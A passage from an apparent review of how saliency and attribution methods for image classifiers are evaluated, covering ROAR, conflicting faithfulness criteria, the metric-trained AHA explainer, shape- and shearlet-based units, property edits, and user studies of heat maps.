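Another approach is to set up a case where the right answer is known in advance. One adds a conspicuous cue to the pictures of one class, trains a network on the modified dataset and checks whether the explanation finds the cue. DecoyMNIST, which has a patch beside each digit, is an example. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text that also verifies that the trained network uses the cue. This step is essential because without it, one knows only that the cue predicts the label.

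A test by Hooker and colleagues shows why the difference matters. They generated examples with 16 numbers each:

x_j = a_j z/10 + d_j η + ε_j/10

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on data with sixteen inputs, only four of which carry information about a variable z. The label is 1 if z is positive. They ranked the twelve uninformative inputs highest, which they considered the worst possible ranking. When they removed inputs in this order without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With ROAR, which retrains the model after inputs are removed, the accuracy stayed the same until all twelve were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed that the ranking was bad.

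However, the twelve inputs matter to the original model. They contain η, the random disturbance that obscures z in the four informative inputs, so a linear model can use them to estimate η and subtract it. Fixing them at a constant value prevents this correction, but a newly trained model can make it using the four informative inputs alone. The drop without retraining was therefore a correct result about the original model, while ROAR gave a correct result about the data.

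Even when a cue is known to matter, a method that finds it may not find other kinds of cues. For example, a method that finds a bright patch in a corner may still miss a network's reliance on a faint texture spread over the whole picture.

### How far the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can each rank a different explanation of the same output first. Their example has four inputs, all equal to 1, and a baseline of 0. The full input scores 20, and changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the score. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drops predicted from an attribution and the actual drops, here for removing single inputs. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed using the two inputs with the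 highest attributions.

| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution predicts every single drop exactly, but its top two inputs preserve only 1 of the 20 points.

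This constructed example shows that reversals can occur, but not how often. The ROAR study contains a large one on real photographs. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest before retraining. With 10% of the pixels kept, ImageNet accuracy was 70.4% for integrated gradients, 63.6% for random pixels and 53.4% for VarGrad, which had been the best method when removing pixels. On the other two collections, integrated gradients also did better than VarGrad when keeping pixels and worse when removing them. Hooker and colleagues considered removal the more useful test because most methods scored about the same when keeping pixels. Sarpong and Commey cite similar findings by Tomsett and colleagues, in which a method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

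Shanklin and colleagues do not think better measurement would remove these conflicts. A selection can mean that its pixels are enough for the decision or that the decision depends on them, and a test can check only one of these claims at a time. They recommend deciding what the explanation should claim in its particular use, choosing the comparisons and scoring rule to match, and reporting the reasons for the choice.

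They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit interact like x3 and x4: together they raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records, this counts against ranking by Shapley values. Looking only at the effects of single corrections would fail, though, for factors like x1 and x2, because either one is enough to cause the penalty and correcting just one would leave the score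 unchanged.

### A method trained on its own test

If a method optimises a test, a good score on that test partly reflects that optimisation. AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues introduced in *Learn to Rank*, openly optimises the deletion and insertion tests. It trains a second network, the explainer, to produce an importance map for any picture in a single run. During training, AHA masks pictures in the order given by the explainer's map, runs the classifier on them and adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

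Gradient descent can't work with an ordinary ranking, because a small change in a pixel's importance either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. AHA therefore replaces the ranking with a table of weights for how strongly each region belongs at each rank, which makes the masks partly transparent. It ranks regions of a grid instead of single pixels, since the explainer could otherwise learn tiny patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. A few extra training steps on a new picture, using the same two scores, can also refine its map.

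The table compares AHA, without refinement, to MDA and TIS on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using the vision transformer ViT-B/16. MDA also optimises deletion and insertion, but separately for each picture. TIS measures the effect of leaving out groups of patches. MAS is a version of deletion and insertion that also accounts for the sizes of the attributions. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
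|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD, difference between the two orders | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| MAS, insertion minus deletion | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 on the scores it was trained for to 0.012 on ROAD. ROAD is not fully independent of those scores, because it also removes pixels in order of importance and differs mainly in how it fills in the removed pixels.

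AHA does not always beat Grad-CAM, even on the metrics it optimises. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, its deletion score was 0.174, much better than Grad-CAM's 0.275. But its insertion score was 0.591, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.627, and refinement raised it only to 0.608.

Schinagl and colleagues also compared the maps with object outlines, using ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches. The overlap was 0.667 for AHA, 0.702 for MDA and 0.586 for TIS. They take this as evidence that AHA's maps are not a by-product of optimising the two scores. However, the explainer is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that may supply object outlines regardless of what the classifier uses.

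Applying an explainer to a different network raises the same doubt. An explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion when applied unchanged to ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for ViT-B/16's own explainer. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that networks which classify correctly tend to rely on similar evidence. Alternatively, a good outline of the object may score well on almost any network. Without refinement, the explainer receives only the picture and the class, so randomising the classifier's weights after training would not change the explainer's map for that class.

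In their most direct test, they added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained ViT-B/16 further on these pictures until it correctly classified all the test pictures of sunglasses with a circle. They then applied the explainer they had trained for the original network. Its map highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Over five refinement steps, which used the altered network's outputs, the map gradually shifted to the circle.

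## What pixel locations leave out, and what people learn from them

In the sunglasses test, AHA's map eventually moved to the white circle, but it does not show which property of the circle mattered. The map would highlight the same pixels whether the network responded to the circle's colour, its round shape or its contrast with the rest of the picture.

### Where a network responds and what it responds to

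Adding colour to the five-pixel example shows why masking cannot determine this. Suppose each pixel can be black, red or blue. Classifier A counts a pixel as 1 only if it is red, while classifier B also counts blue pixels as 1. Both then calculate f as before. For a picture with five red pixels and a black baseline, A and B give the same score for all 32 ways of blacking out pixels, so they have the same minimal sufficient sets, Shapley values and RISE values. But if we turn x3 blue, only B still detects the object.

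Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar objection with a picture of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Rudin argues that knowing which part of a picture a network relies on does not tell the user what the network does with that part. When researchers show only the map for the correct class, readers don't see that the map for a wrong class can look just as convincing.

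Some methods have this problem less than others. RISE's map for "cow" singled out one black sheep in a flock, so maps can depend on the class. A sufficient set is also specific to its class, because a masked picture cannot have both "husky" and "flute" as its most probable label. But even a sufficient set of dog pixels does not show whether the network used the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur.

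*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 people saw heat maps for photographs with at least two objects and had to say which object each map was for. Location can be enough when the objects are in different places, but it doesn't help tell the husky map from the flute map, because both cover the same animal.

Some properties, such as average brightness, have no location. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is at least half the maximum. In an all-white picture of 50,176 pixels, any 25,088 pixels are a minimal sufficient set against a black baseline. One such set is the left half of the picture, although the classifier treats left and right alike. Shapley values give every pixel the same share, which correctly shows that no location stands out, but doesn't show that the label depends on brightness. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations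 for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) warns that saliency maps may even lead people to overlook properties such as brightness and contrast, because the maps draw attention to particular regions.

### Is a set of pixels an explanation?

What a selection of pixels explains depends on what one expects of an explanation. For Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the outcome would change if the initial conditions changed, so that one can answer "what if things had been different" questions. Masking experiments fit this account well because the experimenter changes the picture and records the result.

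In the original five-pixel picture, the set {1,3,4} shows that the decision would have been the same if x2 and x5 had been 0. Together, the sets {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} determine f's decision for all 32 pictures, because f detects an object exactly when every pixel in at least one of these sets is 1. But they don't show the effect of any other kind of change, such as turning x3 blue. Similarly, a selection that covers a dog's ears can show what would happen if the rest of the picture were black, but not what would happen if the ears were floppy.

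Woodward's account does not by itself make "floppy ears" a better explanation than a list of pixel values. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of the account allow high-level explanations but give no reason to consider them better than fine-grained ones. Both count as explanations if changing the thing they cite changes the outcome. Preferring ears to pixels therefore needs another justification, for instance that people can understand ears and recognise them in the next picture. Other accounts require an explanation to describe a mechanism, which a pixel set does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats those accounts separately from Woodward's kind.

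*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) cites research showing that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. Their questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when they don't state Q, which Miller calls the foil. For example, the answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on whether the foil is her leaving it closed, her opening the window or Michael opening the door.

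*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives a condition from the philosopher Lipton for answering "Why P rather than Q?" One must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. According to the paper, people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?"

Suppose a bird's black head adds 5 points to a network's scores for both "crow" and "magpie", while its black belly adds 2 points to "crow" and none to "magpie". Selecting the most important region for "crow" would pick the head, which does not explain why the network chose "crow" rather than "magpie". To find the belly, one has to explain the difference between the two scores. Even then, the location does not show that the belly matters because it is black rather than white.

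A necessary set of pixels comes closer to a contrastive answer, because removing it changes the label. For example, the network labels the colobus monkey "guenon" when its muzzle is removed. But the network determines that alternative label, and the person asking may have had a different one in mind.

There is a good defence of such limited answers. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser according to

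Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This formula falls far short of a law of nature. But if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have been with certain amounts of extra water and fertiliser, they count it as explanatory. Lipton makes a related point about contrastive questions, which *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises: one can answer them completely without knowing all the causes of the event, because only the difference between the two cases matters.

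By the same reasoning, a pixel set fully answers the question "Which pixels are enough to keep this label when the others are black?" Rudin objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. The husky map leaves out too much when someone reads it as an answer to "What made the network classify this as a husky?" Whether the missing detail matters depends on what the person needs to know. A dermatologist who wants to know whether a classifier would still report cancer without the ruler in the picture does not need to know which features of the ruler the network detected, but would need to know them to tell whether a strip of tape would have the same effect.

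Miller's work draws on how people ask for and give explanations. It suggests that an explanation should also help the person who asked for it understand more. Only experiments with people can show whether looking at a pixel set improves their understanding.

### Is the pixel the right unit?

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) argue in *MorphoSHAP* that choosing the unit is a central part of designing an explanation, since Shapley values for pixels and for regions measure different things. Suppose we remove groups of pixels from the five-pixel picture instead of single pixels. With the groups {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}, the drops in f are 1, 1 and 0, so the test no longer misses x1 and x2. With the groups {1,2,5} and {3,4}, both drops are 1, so x5 looks as important as x1 and x2. Superpixels, which P2P also selects, have the same risk because they can merge several structures or split one.

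Grouping pixels also makes explanations more stable. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradient within each superpixel. They then compared maps between paired convolutional networks, using ResNet-18s trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and two existing EfficientNet-B0s for ImageNet. The paired networks' maps were considerably more alike with averaging than without it.

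Averaging can also hide real differences between networks. If one network's gradients for two neighbouring pixels are 1 and 3 and another's are 3 and 1, averaging each pair gives 2, and the maps become identical. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that instability may be less of a problem for someone debugging a specific network. Stable maps are more useful for finding which parts of a picture relate to the label in general, which is closer to data-level importance.

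MorphoSHAP uses shapes as its units. It splits a picture into connected dark and bright areas at different brightness levels and fills in their holes, which produces shapes that are either nested or separate. It labels each shape with one of eight sizes and a geometric type such as "circle" or "elongated". It estimates each shape's Shapley value by replacing shapes with grey.

Prabhakaran and colleagues averaged results over two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP did better than KernelSHAP with superpixels on both the deletion score (0.126 against 0.223, where lower is better) and the insertion score (0.876 against 0.736, where higher is better). On pictures of galaxies, however, a method that builds a tree of regions had a better deletion score than MorphoSHAP, 0.074 against 0.116.

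Since "small circle" means the same in every picture, one can add up these explanations over a whole class, which one cannot do with pixel locations. But the network may be responding to something other than the shape that the name describes. Greying out a red circle removes its colour and texture along with its outline, so a high value for "circle" does not show that roundness mattered. Testing that would require changing the shape and keeping the colour. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when a network relies on fine textures.

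Units other than pixels can separate patterns that lie in the same place. Wavelet coefficients describe how brightness changes at a particular location, scale and direction. In the simplest case, two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.5 become an average of 0.7 and a difference from the average of 0.2. Setting the difference to 0 makes both pixels 0.7, which removes the edge between them but keeps their overall brightness. Blacking out one of the pixels cannot do that. Shearlets, a related system, use elongated patterns in many directions, so they represent edges better than wavelets do.

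*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShearletX, which learns a mask for shearlet coefficients instead of pixels. It optimises the mask to preserve the class probability while keeping few coefficients and little brightness in the resulting picture. It replaces the removed coefficients with noise during optimisation, then converts the remaining ones back into a picture.

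A VGG network correctly classified a photograph of a child playing a harp, and ShearletX's explanation kept the harp and removed the child. ShearletX can also show whether colour matters, since it tends to preserve a colour only if the classification depends on it. For example, it kept the green of a frog.

Kolek and colleagues tested ShearletX on 500 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet18. They scored each explanation by dividing the share of the class probability it preserved by the share of the picture's information it kept. ShearletX scored higher than smooth pixel masks, but the comparison favours it because it was optimised for much the same two goals. It also added few edges that were not in the original picture, while pixel masks without a smoothness requirement added many and in one case produced an artificial barn. ShearletX takes about five times as long as smooth pixel masks.

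### Changing a property instead of a region

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change a named property of a picture, such as fur colour, and measure how the network reacts. The method works as follows:

1. Give an image-editing model an instruction, such as to make the dog's fur darker.
2. Produce a series of pictures in which the edit becomes gradually stronger.
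3. Run the classifier on each picture.
4. Average the size of the change in its output per step.
5. Shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times to test whether such a large average could be due to chance.

Their example of why the steps matter is an age classifier shown pictures of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The classifier might predict an older age for grey hair but a younger one again for white, since some young people bleach their hair. If the probability of "young" goes from 0.9 to 0.4 and back to 0.9, comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect, but the average size of the change between neighbouring pictures is 0.5.

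A test of the method used three ConvMixers, a type of convolutional network, trained to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the label given by both biased networks but not the label given by the unbiased one. Darkening the background changed no labels. But the scores for fur colour were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so on this picture the score alone hardly distinguished the biased networks from the unbiased one.

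Penzel and Denzler also tested how well the score predicts whether an edit will change the label, and compared it with how much each saliency method's map changed after the edit. They chose the best threshold for every method. In the second test, the edit added a colourful patch to pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. Such patches are more common in pictures of harmless moles, so a network can learn to treat them as a sign of health. The table shows how often each prediction was correct.

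| Network | Type | Edit | Property score | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, unbiased | convolutional | fur colour | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| ConvMixer, dark cats | convolutional | fur colour | 84.3% | 67.7% |
| ConvMixer, dark dogs | convolutional | fur colour | 82.2% | 67.1% |
| ResNet18 | convolutional | patch | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | patch | 94.3% | 79.0% |
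| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | patch | 92.9% | 78.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | patch | 95.1% | 80.3% |

The comparison is uneven because the property score is calculated from the network's outputs during the edit, which also determine whether the label changes. With the saliency methods, the change had to be inferred from two maps. Still, the results show that saliency maps can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a property, even when someone compares the maps from before and after the change. Penzel and Denzler intend their method to complement saliency maps, not replace them.

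They also photographed toy animals on a turntable and ran CLIP with a vision transformer on the pictures. The pictures matched the correct name best when the animals were side-on to the camera and worst when they faced towards or away from it. Selecting pixels from a single photograph could not have shown this effect.

The main drawback is that someone has to think of the property first. An editing model can also fail or change something else, so a person needs to check the edited pictures. A pixel selection can suggest properties to test. If it highlights a dog's fur, one can edit the fur's colour and texture separately to find out which matters.

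### What people learn from saliency maps

A common way to test whether people understand a network is to ask them to predict what it will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 14 photographs to 64 people and asked whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in them. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Half also saw heat maps for these pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

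Participants who saw heat maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, and those who didn't see them predicted 55.1% correctly (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so someone who always predicted that it would report the animal would have been right 71% of the time.

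The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who did not. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. The difference is an improvement only if the network did not rely on colour or background, and the study did not establish whether it did.

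Participants did worst when the network had missed an animal, predicting only 36.7% of these cases correctly. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that the maps for missed animals usually highlighted very little. A map can show where the network found evidence but not what evidence was missing.

These participants also had a harder task than the students who used structured attention graphs, because they had to apply what they had learned to new photographs, in which the ears and legs were in different places.

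Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, also asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a picture, but on a single unit inside the convolutional network InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. To help them choose, most participants also saw either photographs that strongly activated the unit or feature visualizations, which are artificial images optimised to do so.

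Participants were right about 67% of the time with feature visualizations, 67% with photographs and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. In another version, the reference photographs were blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit. Accuracy was 66%, so showing people the location helped no more than showing them the whole photograph. The study did not test saliency maps or predictions of a network's final label, but it suggests that pictures of what a unit responds to are not enough either.

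Later studies have not found a consistent benefit from maps. In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from a few examples. Those who saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier did worse than those who saw no maps. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that visual explanations had no effect on performance or confidence when people used an AI system to match images. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), concluded that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results of such studies and that the type of explanation had surprisingly little impact.

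*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), one of several studies that year to test alternatives to ordinary heat maps, used simple line drawings to explain a network's classification of facial expressions. The 19 people interviewed generally found saliency maps unhelpful unless they were overlaid on the photograph. Another 176 people then saw explanations for a fraction of a second. Longer viewing helped them identify the network's label from every kind of picture except the saliency map on its own. But the drawings come from a separate process that is also designed to match the predicted label, so an easily recognised expression does not prove that the network used those lines.

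Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP by asking 43 people to name the object in pictures masked according to an explanation. People succeeded 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, but preferred MorphoSHAP's explanations in 60.1% of comparisons. The naming task measures whether people can recognise what is left of the object, not whether the network relied on it. Conversely, people recognised few CIFAR-10 pictures from the 5% of pixels that were enough for the networks to classify them.

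*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of a vision transformer that classifies bird pictures. It counts an answer as correct if it matches the network's label, even when the label is wrong. Someone who recognises the bird but does not foresee the network's mistake therefore gets the answer wrong. With the paper's own method, participants' average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

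People who predict a network's decisions correctly may still not understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed participants artificial attributions for time series, not images, and some were deliberately less accurate. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions well but described the rule behind them incorrectly. More accurate attributions did not always improve predictions, although more participants could state the correct rule when the attributions were fully correct.

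People may also hope to use a map to spot mistakes, for example when a network that reads chest X-rays responds to something outside the lungs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer at one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network there and at two other sites. For each decision, they measured how concentrated the attribution was in the relevant part of the chest.

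Adding this measure to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the convolutional network, the relationship between location and correctness reversed from one hospital to another. A rule learned at one hospital, such as trusting decisions whose maps highlight the right area, could therefore make error detection worse at another.
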